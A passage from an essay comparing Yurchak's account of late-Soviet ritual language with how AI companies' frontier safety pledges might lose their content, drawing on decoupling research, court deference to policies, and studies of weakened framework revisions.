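Fitzpatrick had raised a broader objection in the London Review of Books in 2006. She thought only someone very committed to the "primacy of language" could believe that the inner decay of the Soviet system had purely linguistic causes, and she pointed out that perestroika was a deliberate intervention. She also thought Yurchak portrayed Soviet institutions as too uniform. Where the state seemed to encourage and discourage the same thing, one institution was often doing the opposite of another.

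Yurchak replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that he had never claimed language was the only cause, or that no reality existed outside it. He argued that official language could not account for all of Soviet life, which is why so much of it stayed invisible until the state collapsed. He agreed that perestroika broke the routine, and repeated that the causes of the collapse were not his subject.

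Platt and Nathans doubt that Yurchak can set the causes aside, since the conditions that made a collapse possible are already part of its explanation. They seem to be right, because Yurchak himself wrote that a powerful system can "unravel when the discursive conditions of its existence are changed", which is hard to read as anything but a causal claim. Platt and Nathans add that detachment from official language went along with absenteeism, drinking at work and a growing informal economy, all of which would have weakened the country regardless of what people thought of the slogans.

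They also point out that other political upheavals have surprised people and then seemed inevitable. Alexis de Tocqueville described the French Revolution as "so inevitable yet so completely unforeseen". In 1913 Tomáš Masaryk, later the first president of Czechoslovakia, wrote that he could not indulge in dreams of Austria's collapse. If people regularly experience revolutions this way, the surprise of 1991 is weaker evidence for a theory about Soviet language.

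### When did the detachment begin?

Platt and Nathans trace the detachment to the Thaw, the relaxation that followed Stalin's death, and argue that housing contributed to it as well as language. The state gave up some of its control over daily life and built so many separate flats that millions of people had literal privacy for the first time. In its official language, the state still claimed authority over the most intimate matters, but officials generally enforced that claim only where they saw a political or social threat. People learned to live as if they had private lives and to play down any political meaning in what they did in them. Platt and Nathans call this an "imaginary private sphere".

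Platt and Nathans's main example is Natalia Baranskaya's story *A Week Like Any Other*, published in 1969. Olga, a laboratory worker with two children, receives a questionnaire that asks, among other things, why women have no children. Her colleagues quarrel over whether the state has a right to ask. Olga tries to end the quarrel by joking, in the style of a production meeting, that she had both her children purely for reasons of state, and she challenges the others to surpass her in quantity and quality, but the quarrel gets worse. On their reading, the mismatch between official words and personal life was still painful in the 1960s, and the comfortable irony that Yurchak describes developed only in the 1970s.

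Platt and Nathans suspect that even then people had to make an effort to be indifferent. Yurchak cites a woman who told the anthropologist Nancy Ries in 1985 that the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov "doesn't exist for us". He says she spoke with sincerity and passion, but Platt and Nathans found that Ries had written that she spoke "smugly". Another of Yurchak's interviewees said that listening to a dissenting fellow student had caused her "repulsion", which is a strong reaction to something that supposedly didn't matter.

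In *The rule of reality and the reality of the rule*, Petre Petrov (2021) argues that Yurchak misrepresented the Stalin period because he misread Lefort, the philosopher from whom he took the paradox that Stalin supposedly concealed. Petrov locates the contradiction inside the ideology, between what he calls the "rule of reality" and the "reality of the rule", whereas Yurchak located it between the ideology and how the party exercised power. Petrov thinks the change began as a slippage between the two "rules". If so, official language could have started to drift without first losing an outside editor.

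Humphrey also doubts that the change began after Stalin. Citing Gasan Guseinov, she notes that in the first years after 1917 "civil marriage" already had meanings ranging from freedom from the church to "abomination". People also read the initials of the party's old name as "Second Serfdom". They were giving official words their own meanings long before the official style froze in the 1950s, perhaps because Stalin was no longer there to edit it.

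### Obedience, power and hidden dislike

Other writers have explained the same kind of behaviour without a performative shift. In *The Power of the Powerless*, Václav Havel (1978) imagined a Czech greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Headquarters delivered the poster with his onions and carrots, and he has hardly thought about uniting the workers. He displays it to tell his superiors that he is obedient and should be left in peace, and to protect himself from informers. A woman who stops at the window could say whether he had tomatoes but probably hasn't noticed the slogan, though she may have hung a similar one in her own office an hour earlier.

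So far this is close to Yurchak. But Havel thinks the greengrocer would balk at a poster that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though it would be true. He needs a noble sentence to hide his fear from himself. So the literal meaning still matters a little, because it has to be something a self-respecting person could agree with. Havel calls this living within a lie, a description that Yurchak rejects for most Soviet people.

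If Havel's greengrocer takes the poster down, his superiors move him to the warehouse and cut his pay, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Most of the people who punish him do so because others expect it of them. Yet Havel thought the refusal was extremely dangerous to the system, because it shows everyone that such displays of loyalty are only a pretence. He also thought an ideology and its language could lose touch with reality altogether only where nobody could compete openly for power, since public scrutiny prevents this in open societies.

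*Acting “As If”* (Wedeen, 1998) examines the cult of President Hafez al-Assad in Syria. Wedeen did two and a half years of fieldwork there and interviewed more than a hundred people. The paper opens with a story about a soldier, M, which she heard from his close friend. A visiting officer ordered the men of a regiment to recount their dreams of the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light the earth with his own face. M said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged, and later explained that by his mother he had meant his country.

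Nobody in that regiment can have believed that the men had really had those dreams. Wedeen argues that the regime gained power by making citizens act as if they revered the leader, so it did not need them to believe. Absurdity may even have helped, because a soldier who repeats a reasonable statement might agree with it, while reporting ladders of fire shows only that he will say what an officer wants to hear. *Ambiguities of Domination* (2015) also describes how the cult made Syrians complicit and isolated them from one another, although many understood this and tried to undermine it.

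The economist Timur Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that social pressure often leads people to misrepresent what they privately want, which he calls preference falsification. They dislike doing it, but they differ in how many others must speak up before they feel safe being honest. Suppose ten employees resent a weekly loyalty meeting. One will complain regardless, another will join if one person has complained, another if two have, and so on up to nine. The first complaint then leads the other nine to complain too. If the employee who was waiting for one complaint decides to wait for two, the first complainer stays alone, though the mood in the office has barely changed.

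Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who made them. Citizens had made their governments look invincible by hiding their dislike of them. Kuran (1989) had already argued that a trivial event can start a government's collapse, and that the collapse looks inevitable afterwards because it exposes the conflicts people had concealed.

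| Account | What people privately think | What happens when someone objects | How the ritual ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yurchak | Varied, and often attached to socialist values | Most people find the objector odd, unless he has authority | A leader asks whether the words are true |
| Humphrey | Many drafters believe the meaning matters | Colleagues argue, sideline him or threaten his job | The losing side of an old argument gains power |
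| Havel | Little belief, with fear behind noble words | Punishment, but also exposure of the game | Open refusals find hidden support |
| Wedeen | Belief is not required | Punishment, or mockery using the cult's own symbols | No fixed ending |
| Kuran | Concealed dislike | Usually nothing, occasionally a cascade | Suddenly, after a small trigger |

The Soviet evidence fits poorly with Kuran's account of private belief. The young mathematician in Yakutsk who loved both Lenin and Pink Floyd wasn't hiding a wish to be rid of communism, and apparently neither was Masha, a school Komsomol member in Kaliningrad. Masha, whom Fitzpatrick quotes from Yurchak's book in the London Review of Books, had loved the "serious and unclear phraseology" since childhood and learned to write it so well that she often couldn't explain her own texts. The problem applies less to Havel, who named Russia as a possible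 exception to his claim that the ideology no longer influenced people.

Soviet dissidents objected for decades without bringing the ritual down, as Yurchak would expect. Kuran can also explain this, since too few people may have been ready to follow them. His theory is hard to refute here because it implies that nobody can predict the trigger. In the Soviet Union the decisive challenge came from the party's own leader, which fits Yurchak's and Humphrey's accounts. Crowds played a much larger part in Prague and Leipzig, where Havel and Kuran are more convincing.

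None of these accounts has to cover everyone. A single Komsomol meeting might have included a believer, a frightened member, a bored one and someone like Masha, all voting for a resolution that would have read the same whatever they thought. Repetition and stiff phrasing show that writers had a reason to be cautious, but not whether anyone had argued about the meaning first. Similarly, a reader cannot tell from an AI company's polished safety framework whether its writers argued over a threshold for months or copied it from a competitor. The reader would have to see the drafts and know what people said when they changed them.

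The Central Committee kept such evidence secret, and Humphrey thinks this is one reason why perestroika surprised outsiders. In one of the drafts, a report on social policy for the 1986 party congress, Smirnov had included a classic passage from Marx saying that individuals under socialism should own only what they need for personal use. Gorbachev suggested taking it out. "It's well known," he said. "What does it give us?" Smirnov answered that it expressed the Marxists' main principle. Two other advisers sat by with blank faces while Gorbachev crossed it out, and Smirnov concluded that Gorbachev had just removed an obstacle to privatisation. The delegates at the congress heard the speech without the passage.

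## By what steps could a company's safety pledge lose its content?

Unlike AI companies, Soviet officials worked under censorship and one-party rule. But organisations in open societies also maintain rules and policies that have little to do with their daily work. Sociologists have explained why without reference to ideology, and their explanations help show how a company's safety pledge could lose its content.

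### Looking like a proper organisation

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, rules and plans because everyone expects a proper organisation to have them. Most theorists in the 1970s assumed that organisations had these structures because they helped to coordinate the work, yet researchers kept finding organisations whose members broke the rules and never carried out the plans. Having the structures brings in money and staff and prevents awkward questions, while an organisation without them looks negligent. A No Smoking sign, for example, protects a firm against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economic forecasts that "no one may read, understand, or believe" can still make a plan respectable to investors.

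These structures often fit the work badly, because general rules don't account for its particulars. An organisation that checked itself closely against its own rules would mostly produce a record of its failures, so it lets its work depart from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Its goals become vague, professionals work without supervision, and managers measure what the organisation does instead of what it achieves. ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients.") Outsiders such as trustees, accreditors and government agencies tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since an inspection would suggest that somebody was incompetent or dishonest.

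Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI system, and its purchasing department asks whether the developer has a safety framework. The developer writes one, with risk thresholds and a review committee, and truthfully tells the bank that it exists. The bank records this and reads no further, so both sides have what they needed. The committee meets every quarter, but the product team chooses release dates without consulting it.

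Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where results are hard to judge. They pointed out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate as easily. An AI model's coding skill is like the car, since customers soon notice when the code fails. Its safety is harder to judge, like the graduate's education. A developer could therefore enforce strict performance standards while treating its safety commitments as ceremony.

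### Doing what the policy requires, to no effect

Decoupling usually meant a gap between policy and practice until Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends had become more common and did more damage. A company that promises to test every model before release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, has a gap between policy and practice, which a leaked email could expose. The gap is between means and ends if a company runs every test on schedule and publishes the scores, but the tests miss the behaviour that later causes harm. A leak would then show only that the company had followed its own rules.

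Bromley and Powell thought pressure for accountability encourages the second kind. When nobody can tell whether an activity works, organisations monitor it more, so their internal structures grow more complicated, they reform themselves perpetually, and they often divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 after three years, which might be an example of perpetual reform but might equally mean the company was learning.

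A company that pledges "We will run these twelve tests" either runs them or doesn't, even if the tests no longer serve the purpose people wanted them for. Losing that purpose is a serious failure, but it is different from ritual speech because the pledge keeps its literal content.

The closest existing work on AI companies is mostly about this sort of failure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies with organisations that suffered famous disasters. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-ring seals in the rocket boosters, but each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. Earlier, somebody would have had to prove that flying was safe, but by the night before the launch, the engineers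 who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could likewise complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster.

They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly. The comparison is also more about practice than language, since NASA's engineers read the O-ring reports literally and argued about them until the evening before the Challenger launch.

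Companies can decouple their practices from their stated policies without intending to. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance when outsiders knew much less than they did. Firms decoupled unintentionally when outsiders made conflicting demands and managers disagreed about what was going on. Both sets of conditions seem to exist at frontier AI companies.

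### When judges accept the document

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the outsiders are courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left fairly unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the mere presence of such structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the regulated organisations end up defining what the law means. Judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little clout, or when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's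 intentions.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used 989 of the opinions to estimate how much this deference helped employers. Each structure that a judge relied on without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning even a partial victory. The drop was about 70% when the judge examined the structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined policy helped an employer nearly as much as an approved one. Judges relied on almost twice as many unexamined structures as they examined and approved. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more.

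Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues couldn't observe the judges' reasoning, but they doubt that this fully explains the pattern, which also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where the law forbids judges from drawing inferences against the employee.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose somebody harmed by a model sues its developer for negligence, and the developer presents its risk committee's minutes, a long test report and the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. A judge who cannot tell whether the tests were any good might infer that a company with such documents took care. Other companies' lawyers would notice and recommend the same documents. After enough cases, courts could come to define care as having a framework.

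Some workplace structures did work, however. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans increased the number of women and minority managers when they had specific goals and timetables and somebody held the employer accountable for them. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. The research on timetables suggests that a document works better if it contains a target that somebody outside the organisation will check.

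### How a draft loses its content

The change could begin with a sincere draft. Imagine that a company's safety team proposes this sentence:

> If a model can disable a power grid in our tests, we will stop training it until an outside laboratory confirms that our safeguards work.

A pledge can first lose content during drafting, because it has several audiences. Safety staff want a firm stop. Investors worry about losing a year to a competitor, customers want the product to stay available, and ministers want something to announce. Legislators may be another audience. In The Intercept (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argued that the technology industry was happy with voluntary principles, or with moderate rules that didn't hurt profits much, but opposed restrictive laws, and that corporate talk of "ethical AI" served this position. The drafters look for wording that all these groups can accept, so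 "stop training" becomes "pause as appropriate".

The audience for a pledge can also change after a company publishes it. As *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts, President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, but in early 2025 Vice President Vance told an international summit that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. The new administration replaced Biden's order with one about removing barriers to American leadership. The companies' pledges were still on their websites, but the government that had asked for many of them had less reason to read them.

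Companies that sign later may skip the argument over wording. A firm that must publish a framework before the next summit will probably open the existing ones and borrow phrases that caused no trouble. Meyer and Rowan wrote that such ready-made building blocks are available for any organisation to assemble. Soviet speechwriters copied for a similar reason, though a company also saves money by copying. Copying can raise standards if companies copy the strictest text, but ratings of frontier frameworks from 2025 suggest that most have not.

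Then the lawyers read the draft. Part of their job is to find sentences that somebody could later use against their client, and "an outside laboratory confirms" is one of them. Which laboratory? What if it refuses, or takes eight months? Each objection is reasonable. After a few rounds the draft might read:

> We may pause development where we determine that this is appropriate, drawing on input from external experts.

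Raphael Max argues that ethical principles for AI can support criticism only if they specify what would count as violating them. The second version of the pledge doesn't meet this condition, because nothing the company did could break it.

Real revisions can be harder to judge. A commenter on *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the third version of Google's framework had made its section on alignment, which concerns whether a model's aims match its developers', merely "exploratory" and "illustrative". But the commenter was glad that it recognised misalignment as a possible risk in one more area. Scientific caution and legal caution look much the same on paper, so nobody outside Google can tell whether researchers or lawyers chose those two adjectives.

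In the fourth step, which most resembles Yurchak's missing editor, the company usually decides what its pledge requires, though anyone may call the pledge vague or claim that the company has broken it. Some of the experts who could judge the wording also work at institutions that take the industry's money. Parviainen (2024), in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, notes that Facebook gave $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics centre. In 2023 a company could pay $75,000 to have its logo displayed at a leading conference on fairness in AI and its name mentioned in the opening and closing remarks. The researchers often remain free to criticise their sponsors, as Parviainen acknowledges, but a company can tolerate a good deal of criticism if it never has to answer it.

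Readers adjust to this. The LessWrong commenter admitted not having read the new version carefully and not really caring about marginal changes, because all the companies' frameworks were so weak or so opaque. That is a sensible reaction for a busy person, but if most careful readers come to share it, companies will have little reason to argue over an adjective.

Finally, the company has to evaluate the employee responsible for the framework. A manager can see that the document came out before the summit and that press coverage was favorable. It is much harder to tell whether the framework would stop a dangerous model, especially if none has appeared. The employee learns that publication counts, much as a Komsomol secretary learned which reports the district committee wanted.

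These steps can overlap or happen in another order, and none requires anyone to want an empty pledge. A company could instead reject the lawyers' edits and publish the first draft.

### What a signature is worth when everyone signs

Suppose there are 200 AI firms, 100 careful and 100 careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A new pledge is demanding enough that 90 of the careful firms sign it but only 30 of the careless ones do. Of the 120 signers, 90 are careful, so an outsider who learns that a firm has signed can raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to 75%.

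Now suppose the pledge becomes vague and everybody expects firms to sign it. 98 careful firms and 95 careless ones sign. The chance that a signer is careful is 98 out of 193, or 51%, which is almost the same as the outsider's initial estimate.

| | Demanding pledge | Vague, expected pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms that sign | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Careless firms that sign | 30 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
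| Chance that a signer is careful | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that a refuser is careful | 12.5% | 29% |

In general, if *p* is the share of careful firms, *a* the chance that a careful firm signs and *b* the chance that a careless firm signs, the chance that a signer is careful is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *a* and *b* are nearly equal, this chance is close to *p*. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

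The bottom row of the table helps explain why firms would keep signing. In the second case only seven firms refuse, and five of them are careless. Signing no longer earns a firm any credit, but refusing still makes it look bad. Havel's greengrocer was in much the same position with his poster, although refusing would have put him at far greater risk.

If outsiders can observe what a firm does, they can still learn from its behaviour what they once learned from its signature. Suppose every signer's own tests call for delaying a release, and 90% of the careful firms then delay but only 30% of the careless ones do. Among signers of the vague pledge, a firm that delays has about a 76% chance of being careful.

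### What staff have reported

There is little evidence about how pledges lose their content inside companies, and most of it predates frontier safety frameworks. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the Silicon Valley employees whose job was to handle ethics across a whole company. Their colleagues tended to think that clever engineers could work out the ethics themselves, that technical problems had technical solutions, and that ethics should not cost the company much. Parviainen cites the study for the view that ethical AI had become an asset to the industry that turned scandals into "ethical issues".

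For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into products. They found both kinds of decoupling, between policies and practices and between practices and outcomes. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a problem was often personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

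These interviews support the idea that companies can reward something other than what their principles call for. But the interviewees worked mostly on issues such as fairness and privacy, and ethics staff may be quicker than their colleagues to notice that the company neglects ethics. Staff also have more to measure under a safety framework with tests and thresholds than under a principle of fairness, so some of these obstacles may now be smaller.

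In a newer paper, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left several frontier companies and publicly complained that products came before safety. They also warn that the teams who attack models to find flaws may document problems without having the authority to change a decision. The paper draws on published accounts and reports no original interviews. People who resign in public are an unusual sample, since satisfied employees rarely issue statements. Still, someone who leaves because a company isn't keeping its promises has taken those promises literally.

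### How far the Soviet comparison holds

Yurchak applied his own ideas to the West in *American Stiob* (Boyer and Yurchak, 2010), an essay on American political humour written with the anthropologist Dominic Boyer. The essay argued that some conditions of Western political and media language, including concentrated control and increasingly standard forms, had appeared earlier in the late Soviet bloc. One sign of this was the appearance of humour resembling *stiob*. In *Styob and the Soviet Superposition*, Borenstein names Stephen Colbert as the most obvious American example, because he spent years in character as a right-wing television host.

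The British writer Mark Fisher (2009) made a blunter comparison in *Capitalist Realism*, calling the target-driven management of schools and public services "market Stalinism". He meant that organisations had come to value "symbols of achievement over actual achievement". Novara Media's *Is This the Most Important Book So Far This Century?* gives the example of pupils who train for tests instead of getting an education. Fisher's Soviet example was the White Sea Canal, where Stalin's wish for a visible monument to progress got in the way of building a useful canal. Market Stalinism is closer to decoupling than to the performative shift, because it concerns false measures of success, whereas Yurchak was interested in what people could do once the words no longer constrained them.

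Nobody seems to have applied Yurchak's account to AI safety commitments in print. There are good reasons to be careful about doing so.

A free press can print an AI company's pledge beside the conduct that contradicts it, and critics don't risk prison. Because anyone can dispute the company's framework, it isn't authoritative discourse in Yurchak's sense. But this freedom to criticize protects a pledge's content only as long as readers are still surprised when a company breaks it.

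Companies also have rivals, which the Communist Party did not have at home. An AI developer can try to win customers by promising more than its competitors or by pointing out their failures. But companies whose pledges contain the same weak clause have little reason to attack each other over it, and Barkett and colleagues argue that competition makes companies treat safety work as an obstacle. Rivalry could therefore make the wording of pledges stronger or weaker.

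A larger difference is that companies can be taken to court over what they say. A Soviet speechwriter was in danger if he departed from the approved form, whatever the words meant, while a company's lawyers worry that somebody will read a sentence literally and show that it was false. Both may end up writing vaguely, but the company's vagueness is evidence that literal meaning still matters to at least one set of readers. Stronger legal penalties for broken promises could therefore lead companies to keep more of their definite promises but make fewer of them.

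Employees can influence how a company treats its pledges by threatening to resign, since an experienced AI researcher can usually find another job. But once the people who care most about the pledges have left, the company may have fewer employees who would object to the next revision.

The last difference is time. Soviet official language became fixed over decades, and by the 1970s most adults had grown up with it. Frontier safety frameworks are only about three years old, and many of the people who argued over the early drafts still work in the field. Three years after Stalin died, party officials were still disputing what their words meant, so even if AI companies were on a similar path, they would probably be near its beginning.

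Most of these objections don't apply to the decoupling theories, because those theories describe firms, hospitals and schools in countries with newspapers and courts. Yurchak's account adds that nobody is left with the authority to judge the official language, and that the audience is no longer shocked when the gap between words and practice is exposed.

### When talk comes before practice

A company may also promise more than it does because it is trying to change. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended this gap in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility. They argued that when a company announces ideals it hasn't reached, employees, customers and critics come to expect more of it and can press it to live up to those ideals. If critics punished every difference between words and actions, companies would learn to talk only about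 what they already did, leaving no ambitious promises to hold them to.

Meyer and Rowan similarly thought that people who publicly express confidence in an organisation also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and they refused to call such ceremonies fraudulent. They took no position on whether decoupling was good or bad overall.

On this view, the arithmetic above was wrong to assume that signing never changes a firm. Suppose instead that one in five careless signers becomes careful because it signed. Under the demanding pledge, 30 careless firms sign and 6 of them improve, so 106 of the 200 firms are now careful. Under the vague pledge, 95 careless firms sign and 19 improve, which makes 119. The vague pledge would then do more good, even though it would still be worse evidence about any single firm.

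But that result assumes both pledges have the same power to improve a firm, which seems to overrate the vague one. Aspirational talk improves a firm through people who can use the words in an argument. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can show her manager a published sentence that promises those tests before release. If the pledge instead says "we may pause development where we determine that this is appropriate", she has to persuade him that a pause is appropriate, just as she would without the pledge.

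## What signs would show that a pledge is becoming ritual?

If a pledge is becoming ritual, some signs should appear in the published text, and others only in how people inside and outside the company treat it. The table lists eight signs, each with a way to measure it and an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' wording converges | Share of sentences in a new framework that closely match a competitor's earlier one | Laws and standards ask everyone for the same content |
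| Discretion replaces checkable clauses | Clause-by-clause comparison of successive versions | The company learned that the old clause was badly designed |
| The text stays fixed while practice changes | Dates of amendments compared with dates of changes in testing and release | A general rule already covers the new practice |
| Progress reports restate the pledge | Share of sentences that contain a new date, result or failure | Details would help attackers or competitors |
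| Nobody can describe a breach | Ask several readers separately what would break the clause, and compare their answers | The duty is open-ended on purpose, like "reasonable care" |
| A known breach draws no response | Count corrections, questions and news reports over the next three months | The breach was trivial, or the company dealt with it privately |
| People find it naive to ask what the words mean | Ask staff what happened the last time somebody did | Everyone except the newcomer knows the answer |
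| Staff quote the pledge ironically | Anonymous interviews, internal messages | People also joke about rules they obey |

An observer learns much from a sign only if it is much more common among ritual pledges than among healthy ones. To use invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks that 20% of pledges have become ritual, which is odds of 1 to 4. If converging wording turns up in 90% of ritual pledges and 75% of healthy ones, finding it multiplies the odds by 90/75, or 1.2, and raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 23%. If a known breach goes unanswered for 80% of ritual pledges and 20% of healthy ones, finding an unanswered breach multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate from 20% to 50%.

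Multiplying the odds eight times, once for each sign, would also be a mistake, because several signs can have the same cause. For example, one cautious lawyer could produce two signs by copying a competitor's wording and removing every checkable clause.

### Two clauses from Seoul

In AGORA's copy of the May 2024 Seoul commitments, the signatories promise in a pause clause not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Several other clauses include the words "as appropriate", such as an earlier one under which signatories "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The four-part test clearly distinguishes the pause clause from these.

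| | Pause clause | "As appropriate" clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | The company must not develop or deploy the model | The company should consider test results |
| Under which condition? | Safeguards cannot keep the risks below the company's thresholds | The company finds it appropriate |
| Who judges? | The company, and outsiders if it publishes its thresholds and results | Only the company |
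| What follows from a breach? | Damage to its reputation | Nothing, since nobody could establish a breach |

Suppose a developer's published threshold is that a model must not help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus. In the developer's own tests, the model gives this help in 30 of 100 attempts despite every safeguard the developer can think of, and the developer releases it anyway. Anyone with the test report can say that the developer broke the pause clause. But if an outside laboratory had sent a warning about the same problem and nobody at the company had opened it, the developer could reply that it had not found it appropriate to consider that evaluation, and no record could prove otherwise.

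The pause clause has weak points too. It has no deadline, so a developer still working on its safeguards can say that they haven't worked yet without conceding that they cannot work. A developer may also be unable to tell how dangerous a model is until after training it, when it is too late not to develop it. The sentence before the clause lets companies continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risks are acceptable, so the companies make the first judgement themselves.

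"As appropriate" can have an innocent explanation. The clause mentions evaluations by home governments, and a company whose government couldn't test models could hardly promise to use the results. But "where such results exist" would have solved that problem and left companies much less discretion. A useful test for a vague phrase with an innocent explanation is whether a narrower phrase would have served the same purpose.

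### The companies' own versions

Signatories then had to write the pause clause into their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, assessed how firmly twelve companies had done this, along with many other parts of their frameworks. The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%, and gave reasons for every score. Companies that wrote "we will" scored higher than those that wrote "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

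One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of halting development when its safeguards fell short. No company scored above 50% on it, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. Meta was among the four highest scorers because it clearly promised to stop. But its promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it would not apply if a competitor had already released a model that could do the same damage.

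Immature science is a better excuse for vague wording in risk analysis than in governance. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score only 39% in risk analysis, so companies had little good wording to copy. In governance it would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and setting them up requires no new science. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, though some of these companies may have auditors who check their AI work and not mention them.

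### From "would" to "may"

Two companies revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI described what it "would" do. By August it had changed many of these verbs to "may", including in its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately, which became "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but its next version, like some Soviet writing, left out who was supposed to act and mentioned only an "appropriate governance function".

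In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) extended this kind of comparison to twelve revisions by seven companies, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what would trigger it. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes too, that share falls to just under half.

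Zhu also compared the changes with the companies' changelogs and announcements. xAI had published neither for any of its revisions. The other companies' accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they showed that something in that area had changed, but not what had changed or whether it had become stricter. If these vague mentions count as unannounced, companies failed to announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

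One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned models that could speed up AI research. The company originally described it as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the factor of two and replaced the dates with "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. After that change, an outsider who wanted to argue that the company had crossed its threshold would first have to argue about what "substantially" means and which part of history to use.

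The researchers may have found that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, in which case they were right to change the text. A company in that position could easily say so, which would help readers tell whether it had learned something or was just weakening its commitment. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new parts. Revisions can also strengthen commitments. When Google DeepMind next revised its framework, it strengthened ten and weakened six.

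Zhu's figures depend on many small judgements about wording, and no other person coded the commitments independently. Anthropic's AI models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks, and Anthropic's own frameworks were among the documents coded. Their coding matched Zhu's well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change properly. The finding that weakening was common is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced.

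### Shared wording and frozen texts

Companies' frameworks should become more alike if the companies copy one another's safest phrases, as Soviet speechwriters did, but also if lawmakers ask them all for the same things. Zhang and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, all call for frameworks that describe how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will use. In China, the seventeen signatories of the industry pledge had identical commitments from the start, and five other companies joined when an updated version came out in July 2025.

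Similar wording across companies' pledges is weak evidence of ritual unless it appears where the companies ought to differ. Two developers can sensibly use the same definition of a biological weapon. But if one sells a chatbot, the other releases model weights, and both describe their testing procedures in the same words, at least one of them probably isn't describing its own work.

The frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 still differed too much to count as hypernormalized language. Amazon spent nearly three pages on how it protects its models and named specific encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

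The texts are also still changing. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and Anthropic's policy had gone through nine published versions when Zhu collected them. Such frequent changes are hard for outsiders to follow. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had put a changed text at the same web address, or under the same version number, without labelling it as new, so two people could accurately quote different wording from what appeared to be the same version. Two of the nine changes were material.

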